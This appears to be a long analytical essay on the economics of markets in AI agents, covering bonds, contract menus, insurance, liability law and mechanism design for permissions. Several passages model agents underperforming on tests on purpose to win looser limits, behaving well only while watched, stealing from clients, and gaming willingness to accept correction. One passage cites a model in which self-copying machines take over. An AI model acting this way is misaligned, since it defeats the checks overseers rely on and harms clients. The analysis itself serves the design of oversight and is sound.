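A perfectly separating menu can still leave outsiders worse off. Suppose each failed task costs outsiders 6, perhaps because faulty code exposes customers' data. A reliable agent then causes them an average loss of 0.3 per task, and an unreliable agent causes 1.8. An unreliable agent's work is worth 7 to the buyer, and the agent could earn 6 elsewhere, so the two gain 1 between them by trading. If the agent's work elsewhere would harm nobody, the trade causes a net loss of 0.8 once the harm to outsiders is counted. The buyer and the agent still want to trade, even when both know the agent is unreliable.

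A rule that makes operators pay for outside harm would lead the unreliable agent to leave, because it would average 5.2 under the plain contract. A reliable agent would stay, since it would average about 8.78 under the guarantee.

Liability deters only operators who can pay for the harm they cause. Suppose one task in 1,000 causes $1,000 of harm, an average of $1 per task. An operator with $100 in assets can't lose more than that, so it expects to pay only $0.10 per task and has little reason to be careful. Lawyers call such an operator *judgment-proof*. One remedy is to require operators to hold enough insurance to cover the harm they could do.

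Some harm comes from many agents acting together, so it is hard to attribute to any one of them. Tomašev and colleagues cite the 2010 "flash crash", which is widely thought to have resulted from automated trading programs reacting to one another. They warn that a similar crash among AI agents could spread to the human economy.

Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes model a more extreme possibility, which Hadfield and Koh discuss in an earlier draft of their chapter. Machines in the model can produce goods for people or copies of themselves, and a few "mutants" multiply too fast. When nobody can perfectly distinguish mutants from good machines, prices fail to direct resources away from the mutants. The mutants take over, and human consumption falls to zero. The model is evidence that the price system can, in principle, fail when participants' types are hidden, though its setting is very different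 from a market in contract summaries.

### Defaults that make parties reveal what they know

Rules can also draw out information while letting people opt out. Courts need default rules for matters that a contract doesn't mention, and the usual advice was to choose what most parties would have wanted. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that courts should sometimes choose a *penalty default*, a term that at least one party dislikes, so that this party has a reason to ask for something else.

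In *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854, a mill had stopped because its crankshaft was broken, and a carrier delivered the shaft late. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the mill's lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect them. Under this rule, a miller who stands to lose an unusual amount has to tell the carrier in advance if he wants protection. The carrier can then take more care and charge him for it. Millers with ordinary losses say nothing and pay the ordinary price.

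A platform could use the same method. Suppose any agent that says nothing sells under the guaranteed contract by default, at a price of 9.5 with a bond of 10. An agent can opt out by declaring that it gives no guarantee, but then it sells at 7. An unreliable agent would average only 6.5 under the default, so it opts out and reveals that it is unreliable. A reliable agent averages 9 under the default, so it keeps the guaranteed contract.

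A menu with a bond of 10 would offer the same contracts and earnings. When every agent makes a considered choice, an enforced default of this kind is therefore a screening device, and whether it is called voluntary or compulsory matters little. The two arrangements differ only for agents that don't choose. A menu without a default leaves a silent agent with no contract, while this default gives it a contract with a bond at stake. A platform could also assign silent agents the plain contract, in which case reliable agents would be the ones that have to make an active choice.

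The plain contract is the safer default for buyers. If the default is the guaranteed contract and an unreliable agent carelessly stays silent, the buyer pays 9.5 for work worth 7. If the default is the plain contract and a reliable agent stays silent, the buyer gets a bargain, and the agent's operator has a reason to be more careful next time.

A default has to be harsh enough that unreliable agents choose to opt out. With a bond of 5, an unreliable agent would average 8 by saying nothing, so it would accept the default along with the reliable ones. Ayres and Gertner recognised that an informed party may prefer to keep quiet and share the terms meant for others. Opting out also has to be easy. With a bond of 10, an unreliable agent gains only 0.5 by opting out, so it would stay silent if doing so required a form that cost more than that to complete.

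The choice must also burden unreliable agents more than reliable ones. MCP's default for unlabelled tools is harsh, but labels are free, so a dishonest server can escape the default as easily as an honest one. The miller's declaration was more credible because he had to pay for the extra protection.

### Insurance as a condition of trade

Compulsory insurance would ensure that someone can pay when an agent fails, but by itself it wouldn't help reliable agents much. Suppose every agent must buy a policy that refunds the buyer 10 for each failed task. Buyers no longer care which agent they hire, so they pay all of them 10. If half are reliable and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge everyone 1.75 to break even, which leaves each agent, reliable or not, with 8.25.

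That is the price at which reliable agents left the market for lemons, and they would leave this one too, because the law can make them buy insurance here but can't stop them from working elsewhere. If the insurer can distinguish the two types, it charges reliable agents 0.5 and unreliable ones 3, leaving them with 9.5 and 7. Insurance transfers the buyer's problem of telling agents apart to the insurer, which may be better equipped to solve it. If the insurer can't test agents directly, it can offer them another menu, made up of policies with different deductibles (the part of each loss the customer bears).

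Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, set out how insurers might learn to distinguish agents. Their proposals include tests of performance, attempts to make the agent misbehave, pooled records of incidents, and technical standards that an agent must meet to get cover. One existing standard, AIUC-1, requires tests every quarter. (Three of the authors, including Trout, work for the company that maintains it.)

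Their recommendations for governments include mandatory reporting of severe incidents but not mandatory insurance. They expect standards to spread mostly through commerce, as happened with electrical goods. In 1894, insurers worried about electrical fires helped to found Underwriters Laboratories, which tested and certified equipment. No law required its mark, but insurers and retailers came to expect it. Electrical codes began to require approved certification for some products only after years of voluntary use.

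Insurance can become a condition of trade without a law if enough trading partners insist on it. For example, financiers won't lease aircraft to airlines without adequate cover. Trout and colleagues also cite workers' compensation in the United States, where lawmakers clarified employers' liability and made insurance compulsory in the early 1900s. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, but better technology and safety practices contributed, so the decline doesn't show how much difference the mandate itself made.

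Trout and colleagues argue that competition for customers also makes it hard for insurers to demand better precautions. They think that earlier agreement on minimum requirements for cyber insurance could have sped up the spread of multi-factor authentication, which adds a second check at login, such as a code sent to a phone. They think it could also have softened the surge of ransomware that drove up premiums in 2020 and 2021. They want oversight bodies and reinsurers, which insure the insurers, to press for such requirements.

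Insurers probably could not support a legal mandate yet. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at the Lloyd's insurance market thought their customers managed AI risks adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents comes from older policies that neither mention nor price it.

Many losses may also occur at once, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at those suppliers for now, so a law could require full cover that no insurer sells. For the largest disasters, they suggest an arrangement like the one for American nuclear power, in which private insurers cover roughly the first $500 million, the industry collectively covers about $13 billion, and the government covers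 the rest.

### Laws that agents already trade under

Existing law already applies to trades made by agents. In the United States, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because an "electronic agent" helped form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, lets electronic agents form contracts even if no person reviews the terms.

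Parties can vary most of that Act by agreement, but no contract can remove its protection for people who make a mistake while dealing with an electronic agent. They can sometimes undo the transaction if the agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error.

Companies may also have to answer for what their agents tell customers. Trout and colleagues describe how Air Canada had to honour a refund policy that its chatbot had invented.

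The European Union's Digital Services Act requires many online marketplaces to collect traders' names, addresses and other details before letting them sell to consumers. This partly solves the problem of replaceable names for the businesses behind agents. The rule exempts small marketplaces and doesn't cover sales between businesses, so it would miss many cases of one agent hiring another. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will also apply to software. They cover injury and some damage to property and data, but not money lost through a bad contract summary.

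None of these laws requires a trading agent to reach a particular success rate, publish its success rate, or post a bond. They mostly determine whether a contract exists and who is responsible for it.

Hadfield and Koh discuss filling the gaps with a law that would require every agent that makes contracts to be registered to a person or company responsible for it. But few legal systems hold people liable for events they could neither foresee nor control, and users may not be able to control an agent given instructions as general as "go make $1 million". They also discuss giving agents legal personhood, so that people could sue them. The agents would then need their own assets for courts to seize, which is close to requiring a bond.

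They also raise open questions about whether to license agents that work in fields such as law and finance, whether public or private bodies should do the licensing, and whether to confine agents to approved platforms.

### eBay's guarantee

The best evidence on a uniform rule in an online market comes from human sellers. In 2010, eBay introduced a guarantee that covered most purchases. A buyer whose item never arrived or didn't match its description could get a refund, and eBay could recover the money from the seller. Sellers couldn't opt out without leaving the site.

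eBay already gave its best sellers a "Top Rated" badge, so researchers could study how a compulsory guarantee interacts with reputation. Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2016), in *Reputation and Regulations*, found that the guarantee reduced the extra price that badged sellers could charge. Low-quality sellers left at a higher rate, and the remaining sellers improved. They estimated that the guarantee raised total welfare by 2.9%.

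These results support using binding rules against both hidden type and hidden action, since bad sellers left and the others behaved better. But good sellers' reputations were worth less once eBay protected every buyer, which weakened one incentive to earn a good reputation.

The guarantee had advantages that an open market for agents may lack. eBay controlled the whole site and could usually collect from sellers. Its buyers could also tell when a parcel was missing or a camera was broken, whereas the planner in Mittal's example noticed nothing wrong.

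### What uniform rules cost

Defenders of menus reply that a uniform rule can exclude agents whose work buyers want. In the running example, suppose every agent must post a bond of 12. With only reliable agents in the market, the price is 9.5, and they average 8.9. An unreliable agent would average 5.9, so it leaves to earn 6 elsewhere. Under the cheapest separating menu, reliable agents earn 9.08 and unreliable ones earn 7. The rule makes both types worse off and doesn't help buyers, who pay what the work is worth either way. Some buyers would be happy with cheap work that succeeds 70% of the time, perhaps because they can easily check it.

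A smaller compulsory bond might let unreliable agents stay, but then both types would post it and buyers couldn't use it to tell them apart. Whether exclusion is worthwhile depends on who bears the harm. The market is better off without unreliable agents when each failure costs outsiders 6, but not when failures hurt only a buyer who knew the odds.

Fixed costs are hard on small sellers, even honest ones. Suppose a compulsory audit costs 5,000 a year. A reliable agent earns at most 1 more per task in this market than elsewhere, so it will leave if it completes fewer than 5,000 tasks a year. An unreliable agent earns 7 per task here and 6 elsewhere, so with 10,000 tasks a year it still gains 5,000 by staying, after paying for the audit. Unless the audit also fails unreliable agents, it removes sellers for being small rather than for being unreliable.

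Rules can also be wrong in ways that are hard to predict. Madmon and Tennenholtz used data on bargaining between 13 language models to calculate which models two self-interested users would choose. Restricting both users to Google's Gemini models raised their combined welfare by about 11%, but only if the platform also excluded one outdated Gemini model. If that model stayed available, both users might choose it and do worse than with no restriction. An optional scheme that recommended particular models, and gave users vouchers when both followed the recommendation, raised welfare more, by about 30%. The vouchers cost about a tenth of the original welfare. These figures are calculated from average results, so they don't establish how real users would respond. Madmon and Tennenholtz also acknowledge that some markets may do better without intervention.

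Vouchers need a platform that can pay them, and many decentralised markets have no authority that can impose or enforce payments. A menu has the same weakness when its agents can move to another platform after a failure. A narrower binding rule could help by requiring every agent to have an identifiable operator who pays for harm to outsiders. The parties would still settle prices, bonds and guarantees themselves, and buyers could still purchase cheap work from agents that fail often if the operators could pay for the damage.

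## Which agents can imitate which

Whether a menu of contracts works depends partly on which agents can pass for which others. Unreliable agents may pose as reliable ones, but an agent might also pose as worse than it is if the contract for worse agents requires less of it.

Economists usually assume that each type of agent can freely mimic every other (Ball and Kattwinkel, 2019), but some claims need proof. A qualified electrician can pass as unqualified by leaving her licence at home, but an unqualified one has no licence to show. Green and Laffont (1986), in *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, studied what a designer of rules can achieve when the claims an agent can make depend on its true type.

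*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), a preliminary and purely theoretical paper, applies this idea to AI agents. It ranks types of agent by what each can prove. An agent can imitate a less capable type by failing tests on purpose, but it can't imitate a more capable type because it can't pass the harder tests. Two agents with the same abilities but different aims rank equally, so each can imitate the other.

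A claim, or *report*, can be anything an agent does that affects its later terms, such as how it scores on a test, how it behaves during a trial period, or what it chooses from a menu.

### When honest reports are enough

Designers of rules rely on a shortcut called the *revelation principle*. If agents would reach an outcome under some complicated set of rules, they can also reach it under rules where each agent simply reports its type and honesty is its best policy. The designer therefore has to compare only rules of this kind. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and Roger Myerson later developed it much further.

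To see why it works, suppose each agent reports its type and the platform then does whatever that type would have done under the original rules. An agent could gain by lying only if it could have gained by copying another type under those rules, and then it would already have done so.

A client that considers only rules under which agents report truthfully can miss the best rule when agents can make only some claims. Suppose a registry has three grades, and an agent can exaggerate by one grade but not by two. Every agent wants to be hired, and the client wants only agents from the top two grades. If the client hires everyone who reports the middle or top grade, bottom-grade agents will report the middle grade and be hired. If it hires only those who report the top grade, middle-grade agents will exaggerate and be hired, but bottom-grade agents can't. The client can therefore get exactly the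 agents it wants only by using a rule that leads middle-grade agents to lie.

*Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) gives the condition that rules this out in its setting: if one agent can pass for a second and the second can pass for a third, the first must be able to pass for the third too. Without that condition, finding the best rule is NP-hard even when there are only two possible outcomes, such as hiring an agent or not. This means no known method finds the best rule efficiently in every case.

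Bergemann and colleagues assume the condition holds, which it does if agents can withhold evidence of their skill but never forge it. Their theory would not cover a market in which agents can exaggerate a little. Singh and Wittman (2001) suggest that Green and Laffont's condition for the revelation principle may be too restrictive. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) notes that in classical models of this kind, each piece of evidence is either free or impossible to produce. Mittal's credential falls between these two cases because an unreliable agent can get it, but only at a price.

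### Lying first and disobeying afterwards

An AI agent acts after it reports its skill level, so the rules have to make it obey as well as tell the truth. Suppose a platform supervises agents that report high skill and leaves the others alone, assuming they can't do much harm. A skilled agent earns 9 by reporting honestly and doing its job. If it reports low skill and then does the simple work expected of it, it earns 7. If it reports honestly and then tries to steal, the supervisor stops it and it earns nothing.

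Neither deviation alone makes the agent better off. But if the agent reports low skill, does the simple work and also steals 5, which a real low-skill agent wouldn't know how to do, it earns 12. A designer who checked separately for lying and for disobedience would miss this combination.

Bergemann and colleagues therefore require that an agent do at least as well by reporting honestly and then obeying the mechanism as by making any false report it can and then taking any action it can. They prove that the revelation principle holds given this requirement and their ranking of types.

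### Permissions that depend on tested ability

The main example involves permissions and no money. To make it concrete, suppose a client hires an agent to repair a program, and the agent chooses what share of the code to rewrite. The right share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and only the agent will learn what it is. The agent's capability, *c*, is the largest share it can rewrite. Its bias, *b*, is how much more it would like to rewrite than it should. The client's loss is the square of the gap between the share the agent rewrites and the right share.

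The client can limit the damage with a cap on how much the agent may rewrite. A tight cap restrains a biased agent but also stops it from doing a large repair when the program needs one. With a bias of 0.2, the best cap is 0.8. The cap then makes a difference only when the right share is above 0.6, and in those cases the right share averages 0.8. In general, the ideal cap is

min(*c*, 1 − *b*)

because a cap above the agent's own capability has no effect.

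The client knows how bias varies with capability but doesn't know an individual agent's capability. It can base the cap on the capability the agent demonstrates. Every agent in the example prefers a higher cap, so if the cap fell as demonstrated capability rose, a more capable agent would do worse on purpose. Agents will demonstrate everything they can do only if the cap never falls as demonstrated capability rises.

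The following table uses two of the paper's relationships between bias and capability, for capabilities from 0.5 to 1.

| Capability *c* | Bias if it falls with capability (0.5 − 0.4*c*) | Ideal cap | Bias if it rises with capability (0.4*c* − 0.1) | Ideal cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
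| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If more capable agents are less biased, the ideal cap always rises with capability. The client can offer each type its ideal cap, and no agent gains by hiding what it can do. A weaker, more biased agent would like a looser cap but can't pass the test for it. The client therefore does as well with this menu as it would if it knew everything about the agent.

If more capable agents are more biased, the ideal cap peaks near 0.79 and then falls to 0.70 for the most capable agent. Offered those caps, that agent would demonstrate a capability of only 0.79 to get the looser cap. The client wants caps that fall for the most capable agents, but agents report honestly only if caps never fall as capability rises. The best compromise is a single cap for all agents. It does as well as any menu of caps, so the client gains nothing by asking agents to reveal their capability.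 When capabilities are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the best common cap is about 0.75.

In this example, the client loses little by being unable to ask. With the most capable agent, the client's average loss is 0.072 without a cap, 0.055 with the common cap, and 0.054 with the ideal one, so the common cap reduces the loss nearly as much as the ideal cap does.

Proposition 3 in the paper generalises these results. A menu of caps does as well as full knowledge exactly when min(*c*, 1 − *b*) never falls as capability rises. This condition holds whenever bias never rises with capability. If bias never falls with capability, the best menu does no better than one common cap.

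In mixed cases, the menu works for some agents and not for others. Suppose bias is 0.08 at a capability of 0.5, climbs to 0.48 at 0.75, and returns to 0.08 at 1. With capabilities again spread evenly, all agents between about 0.57 and 0.84 share a cap of about 0.57. Above that range, the cap rises with capability until it reaches 0.92. An agent can thus earn more freedom only by proving that it is too capable to belong to the untrustworthy middle group. (To find the caps, the client fits the closest curve to *b*² that never rises with *c*, subject to the limits on capability. The cap is one minus the square root of that curve.)

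The proposition covers only menus made of upper limits. More complicated sets of permissions sometimes do better, though Bergemann and colleagues report that upper limits do nearly as well as the best sets in simulations. The example also gives every agent of a given capability the same bias.

### When every agent can make every claim

Another example in the paper assumes the opposite, that any agent can make any report, because all agents are fully capable and differ only in bias.

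In this case, Proposition 4 shows that a single cap on all agents does at least as well as any menu of permission sets. The cap is 1 minus the square root of the average squared bias, and the proof requires that no agent's bias exceed it. Suppose half the agents have a bias of 0.1 and half a bias of 0.3. The client would like to cap them at 0.9 and 0.7, but the more biased agents would claim to be the less biased ones, so the best it can do is cap everyone at about 0.78.

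Paying agents to accept the tighter cap doesn't help either. To make up for its own average loss, the more biased agent would need at least 0.051 to accept a cap of 0.7 instead of 0.9, while the less biased agent would need only 0.019. Any payment large enough to attract the more biased agent, which the client wants to restrain, therefore also attracts the less biased one. Single crossing runs in the wrong direction here because the more biased agent loses more under the tighter cap.

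Payment does help when imitation is one-sided. In the earlier case where bias rises with capability, the most capable agent would accept its ideal cap of 0.70 for a payment worth about 0.027 to it, and less capable agents couldn't collect that payment because they couldn't pass the test. More generally, it follows from the paper's Proposition 2 that payments can fail to secure honest reports only when imitation forms a loop, with each agent able to pass for the next and the last able to pass for the first. A strict ranking by capability contains no loops, but two equally capable agents with different aims form one. (The model treats rewards as free to the designer, while a platform would have to find the money.)

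A designer facing several agents can also use their beliefs about each other. In another of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, every agent can make every report, but agents of different types have different beliefs about who else is in the market. The designer pays each agent according to how well the beliefs of its reported type predict the other agents' reports. Suppose one type thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent is of type H, and another type is certain of it. Each type's expected score is then 2/9 higher if it reports honestly than if it imitates the other type. With large enough rewards, the designer can obtain any behaviour the agents are capable of.

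That result is fragile in practice. If honest agents believed that 30% of other agents were opportunistic, and opportunistic agents believed that 31% were, the proof would require multiplying the scores by 5,000 times the most an agent could gain by lying. The designer would also need to know what each type believes. And honesty is only one possible equilibrium, so the agents might coordinate on another one.

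Payments tied to results are more practical. If the designer could observe both what the agent did and what the situation called for, it could set a payment for every combination and get exactly the behaviour it wanted. A bond is a rough version of this, since it depends only on whether a check found a failure.

### Skill, intentions and the market for agents

Bergemann and colleagues don't model a market, so applying their theory to agents on sale takes some inference. Menus should sort low-skill agents better than opportunistic ones, because tested skill is harder to fake than good intentions. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time will usually fail a well-guarded test designed for agents that succeed 95% of the time. An opportunistic agent that can succeed 95% of the time will pass that test, and can behave well for as long as it thinks someone is watching.

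For skill, a simple menu may be enough. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) suggests that simple cut-off rules may arise where people can hide favourable evidence but not fabricate it. But if operators can swap models after the test, a low-skill agent can pass for a reliable one, so skill can also be imitated in both directions.

The permissions example also suggests that, as with the caps, an agent should never gain freedom by showing less skill. Suppose agents handle clients' payments and could steal 20, and the platform requires an entry bond of slightly more than 20 only from agents that take the guaranteed contract. A skilled opportunist would choose the plain contract, which is meant for less skilled agents. It would earn 7 on the task, 2 less than it would average under the guarantee with a bond of 10, but it could then steal 20 without losing a bond. The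 platform can prevent this by denying agents on the plain contract access to clients' payments.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the theory to relationships that continue over time. It separates what an agent can do from what the designer authorises it to do. A platform might test a new agent's skill immediately but give it access to money in stages, using the prospect of more access to reward good conduct. In Tian's model, removing all uncertainty about an agent's type doesn't generally produce the best possible outcome if its actions remain hidden. Likewise, even a perfect test of an opportunistic agent's skill wouldn't show a buyer how it will behave on the next job.

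### Willingness to accept correction

Any agent can easily display good intentions, so a menu needs a display that makes an ill-intentioned agent lose more than a well-intentioned one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) suggests that an agent's willingness to ask for human input might signal that its aims are good. When a human replaces an agent's choice with the one the human prefers, an agent whose aims differ from the human's loses more than one that shares them. The paper offers this as a speculative application of Spence's theory of signalling to future AI systems.

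In the program-repair example, the idea works if the client corrects every decision. An agent with bias *b* loses *b*² each time the client imposes the right answer, which is 0.01 for a bias of 0.1 and 0.09 for a bias of 0.3. If the client paid a reward worth 0.05 for each decision submitted, the less biased agent would accept and the more biased one would decline. The asymmetry that made paid caps fail is useful here, because the client now wants the trustworthy agent to accept.

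Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield saw a problem with counting how often an agent asks. It can ask only about decisions where it already agrees with the human or loses little by giving way. They thought a design based on what the agent asks about might do better, but they didn't work one out.

An opportunistic agent would easily exploit this. Suppose it plans to do 95 of its next 100 tasks properly and steal 20 on each of the other five. Buyers pay agents that accept correction an extra 2.5 per task, or 250 in all. A correction stops a theft but carries no penalty.

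| How much the client corrects | What accepting correction costs the opportunist | What it still steals |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tasks that the agent chooses | 0 | 100 |
| 20 tasks that the client chooses at random | 20 on average | 80 on average |
| All 100 tasks | 100 | 0 |

The agent accepts in all three cases, because even full correction costs it less than the extra 250. The client therefore can't tell from the agent's acceptance whether it is a thief. Full correction still protects the client by stopping the thefts.

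A smaller reward would make the signal informative in some cases. If the reward were 0.5 per task, or 50 in total, the opportunist would refuse full correction but still accept random correction of 20 tasks. But a client willing to review every task has little need for a signal. Random correction would deter the opportunist only if the client also penalised the thefts it found, which would make the arrangement a bond again.

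Letting a client correct an agent does not test the agent's skill either. A well-meaning, low-skill agent would welcome correction because the client would be fixing its mistakes, and the client can correct only the mistakes it recognises.

### What to measure

Bergemann and colleagues take the relationship between capability and bias as given and offer no data on it. In a market, the corresponding question is whether agents that do better on skill tests are more or less likely to cheat. Either is plausible, because a skilled agent can earn more from honest work and so has more to lose by cheating, but it may also see more ways to cheat and get jobs where there is more to steal.

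A researcher could test the skill of a sample of agents on sale, using questions their operators haven't seen. The researcher would then give the same agents ordinary-looking jobs in which cheating appears safe, such as work billed by the hour where the researcher knows how long it should take. These jobs should be well within each agent's tested ability, so that low skill is unlikely to explain a bad result. Existing registry reviews would be a poor substitute, because almost none of those that Xiong and colleagues collected came with evidence of a payment or task.

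A single correlation between skill and honesty wouldn't be enough. In the mixed example above, the correlation between skill and bias is exactly zero, although agents in the middle are up to six times as biased as those at either end. The researcher should estimate how much freedom a buyer could safely give agents at each level of skill, and check whether that amount rises with skill. A menu that grants more freedom for more skill would work where the amount rises, but a single limit for all agents would do as well as a menu where it falls.

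The study would also have to record how much honesty varies among agents of equal skill. If half the most skilled agents have a bias of 0.1 and half a bias of 0.3, the skill test can't separate them, and the platform again has to use a single cap of about 0.78 for that group.

The relationship between agents' skill and honesty could change once a platform starts to rely on it. If agents that pass the hardest test get the most access to clients' money, skilled opportunists have more reason to enter the market and take that test. A platform that found its most skilled agents to be its most honest would need to check again after introducing the menu of tests and access levels.

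## Whether failures can be found and penalties collected

Most of the bonds discussed so far depend on checks that never flag good work by mistake and on agents with enough money to lose. If either condition fails, fewer bonds work, and sometimes none do.

### Checks that make mistakes

Suppose a check flags bad work with probability *d* and good work with probability *e*. An agent that fails on a share *f* of its tasks then has a found failure rate of

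*f* × *d* + (1 − *f*) × *e*

If a check flags bad work with probability *d* and good work with probability *e*, it flags a reliable agent's work with probability 0.05*d* + 0.95*e* and an unreliable agent's with probability 0.30*d* + 0.70*e*. The difference is 0.25(*d* − *e*), so a bond can separate the two agents only if the check flags bad work more often than good work.

If the check catches half of all bad work and wrongly flags 10% of good work, it flags 12% of a reliable agent's tasks and 22% of an unreliable agent's. With a premium of 2.5, the bond must be more than 11.4 and at most 20.8. But a bond of 11.4 would cost a reliable agent an average of 1.36 per task and leave it with 8.14, so it would leave the market for the 8.5 it can get elsewhere.

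| Share of bad work flagged | Share of good work flagged | Reliable agents' found failure rate | Unreliable agents' found failure rate | Bond must be more than | Reliable agents' average earnings at that bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 5% | 30% | 8.33 | 9.08 |
| 50% | 0% | 2.5% | 15% | 16.7 | 9.08 |
| 50% | 2% | 4.4% | 16.4% | 15.2 | 8.83 |
| 50% | 10% | 12% | 22% | 11.4 | 8.14 |
| 100% | 10% | 14.5% | 37% | 6.76 | 8.52 |

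False alarms do much more damage than missed failures. If a check misses half of the failures, the platform can double the bond, and reliable agents lose no more on average than before. False alarms fall mostly on reliable agents, because they produce more good work. In this market, reliable agents stay only if checks flag their work as failed at most 40% as often as unreliable agents' work, which requires *e* to be no more than about a tenth of *d*.

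Judging many tasks together helps, as it did with the bond held over a newcomer's first 20 tasks. Suppose a bond of 300 covers 100 tasks, and the agent loses it if the check flags 18 or more. If the check flags 12% of a reliable agent's tasks and 22% of an unreliable agent's, the reliable agent has a 5% chance of losing the bond and the unreliable one an 86% chance. The unreliable agent would lose 259 on average to collect 250 in premiums, so it declines to post the bond. The reliable agent loses only about 0.15 per task. These figures assume that the check's mistakes are independent. They won't be if the check wrongly flags a reliable agent's answers because of their formatting, since it will then flag that agent repeatedly.

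### Who gets the money

Reliable agents lose so much to false alarms partly because the platform destroys the bonds. Paying the bonds to buyers would again remove that waste, because buyers would pay more for guaranteed work. The bond would have to be larger, because the higher price also attracts unreliable agents. It would have to exceed 10 ÷ (*d* − *e*), which is 25 for the check that catches half of bad work and flags 10% of good work. Reliable agents would then average the full 9.5, but a false complaint would earn the buyer 25 on work worth only 10.

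The platform could instead share the forfeited bonds equally among all agents that took the guarantee. Reliable agents would again recover their average loss, and buyers would gain nothing by complaining. This works badly if one operator owns many of the agents, because an operator with 60% of them would get back 60% of every bond it forfeited. Agents that check one another's work would also gain a little by marking their rivals' work as failed.

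Another option is to make complaining risky. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), the agent deposits a stake, and its work counts as successful unless the buyer challenges it within a set period by posting a bond of the same size. If software can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides. Suppose each side puts up 10 and the winner takes both deposits. A false complaint then pays only if the panel is wrong more than half the time. But the bond will also deter some honest buyers. A buyer with a 60% chance of proving a real failure expects to gain 2, which isn't worth it if preparing the case costs 3.

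Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects*, design a protocol for damage that agents do to customers' systems, such as deleting too much of a database. The operator's bond sits in a vault that neither side can open alone. A customer who claims damages posts a bond, and the claim succeeds unless someone disputes it by posting another. If the claimant's bond is *b*, the challenger's is *γb*, and examining the claim costs *c*, a challenge is worthwhile only if the chance of winning exceeds

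(*γ* + *c*/*b*) ÷ (1 + *γ*)

With two bonds of 10 and an examination that costs 1, a challenge is worthwhile only if the claim is more than 55% likely to be false. With two bonds of 1, that threshold rises to 100%, so nobody would challenge even a claim that was certainly false. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that small claims will remain exposed in this way until someone pays people to watch them.

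### Agents that cannot pay

A bond can't deter an agent that doesn't have the money. *The Agent Economy* (2026) argues that the money has to be locked up before the work begins, because nobody can take an agent to court. (A buyer can sometimes sue the operator instead, unless the operator is judgment-proof.)

The simplest deposit is the agent's fee. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes holding the fee in escrow until the work passes an evaluation, and requiring extra collateral from providers whose agents handle clients' funds. In the running example, an agent that forfeits its fee loses 9.5. That covers the bond of 8.33 needed if checks are perfect, but not the bond of more than 16.7 needed if checks miss half of the failures.

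Bonds also tie up a lot of money when an agent does many tasks at once. An agent with 1,000 tasks in progress and a bond of 8.33 on each has about 8,330 locked up. The platform might accept a smaller reserve for all the tasks together. Suppose each failure costs the agent 10 until a reserve of 3,000 runs out. An unreliable agent expects about 300 failures, so it would lose most of the reserve, which is more than the 2,500 it would collect in premiums. Low-skill agents therefore decline the guarantee. But an opportunistic agent could deliver nothing of value on any of the 1,000 tasks, collect 9,500, and lose only 3,000.

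Bindschaedler and colleagues' protocol prevents this by allowing a new action only if the bond covers all open exposure plus the most the new action could cost. This fully protects customers, but an operator can take on only as much work as its savings allow.

### Inspecting some of the work

Good checks are often expensive, so a buyer may want to inspect only some of the work closely. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, models a buyer who can't see which AI model a provider uses. The buyer first gets a rough, nearly free signal, such as whether a program compiles, and can then pay an expert to inspect the program. The contract states in advance which signals will lead to an inspection and what the provider earns after each result.

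Sometimes inspection uses up everything the buyer could gain. In one of their examples, a good model costs the provider 1 to run and produces work worth 2, while a bad model costs nothing and produces nothing useful. The free signal is the same for both, and an inspection costs 1. The buyer pays 1 for the inspection and 1 for the good model, so it gains nothing, even though the work creates a surplus of 1 before inspection costs.

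With random inspection, a buyer can inspect half as often and double the payment for passing. The provider has the same incentive as before, and inspection costs half as much. The buyer can always repeat this change to save more, so no contract is optimal. In the contracts closest to the ideal, the buyer promises enormous payments that it has almost no chance of having to make.

Garbuz and colleagues give two restrictions that each solve this problem. One forbids the buyer from paying more after an inspection than it would have paid without one. The other assumes that the buyer can't commit to an inspection rate, so the provider finds random inspection credible only if the buyer would be equally happy to inspect or not. In a worked example, the best contract without randomness costs the buyer 6.6. Random inspection lowers this to 6.375 under the first restriction and 6.315 under the second,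 savings of about 3% and 4%.

When agents post bonds, their savings limit how rare inspections can be. Suppose a lawyer charges 50 to review a contract summary that is worth 10. If the platform has one summary in 72 reviewed and deducts the cost from the guaranteed price, that price falls from 9.5 to 8.81. An unreliable agent still gains 1.81 by posing as reliable, and the chance that a lawyer catches a failure is only 0.42% per task, so the bond must be more than 433. Reliable agents are left with about 8.5, just enough to keep them in the market, so more frequent reviews would drive them away. Rarer reviews would require an even larger bond. An operator with 100 summaries awaiting possible review would already have to lock up more than 43,000.

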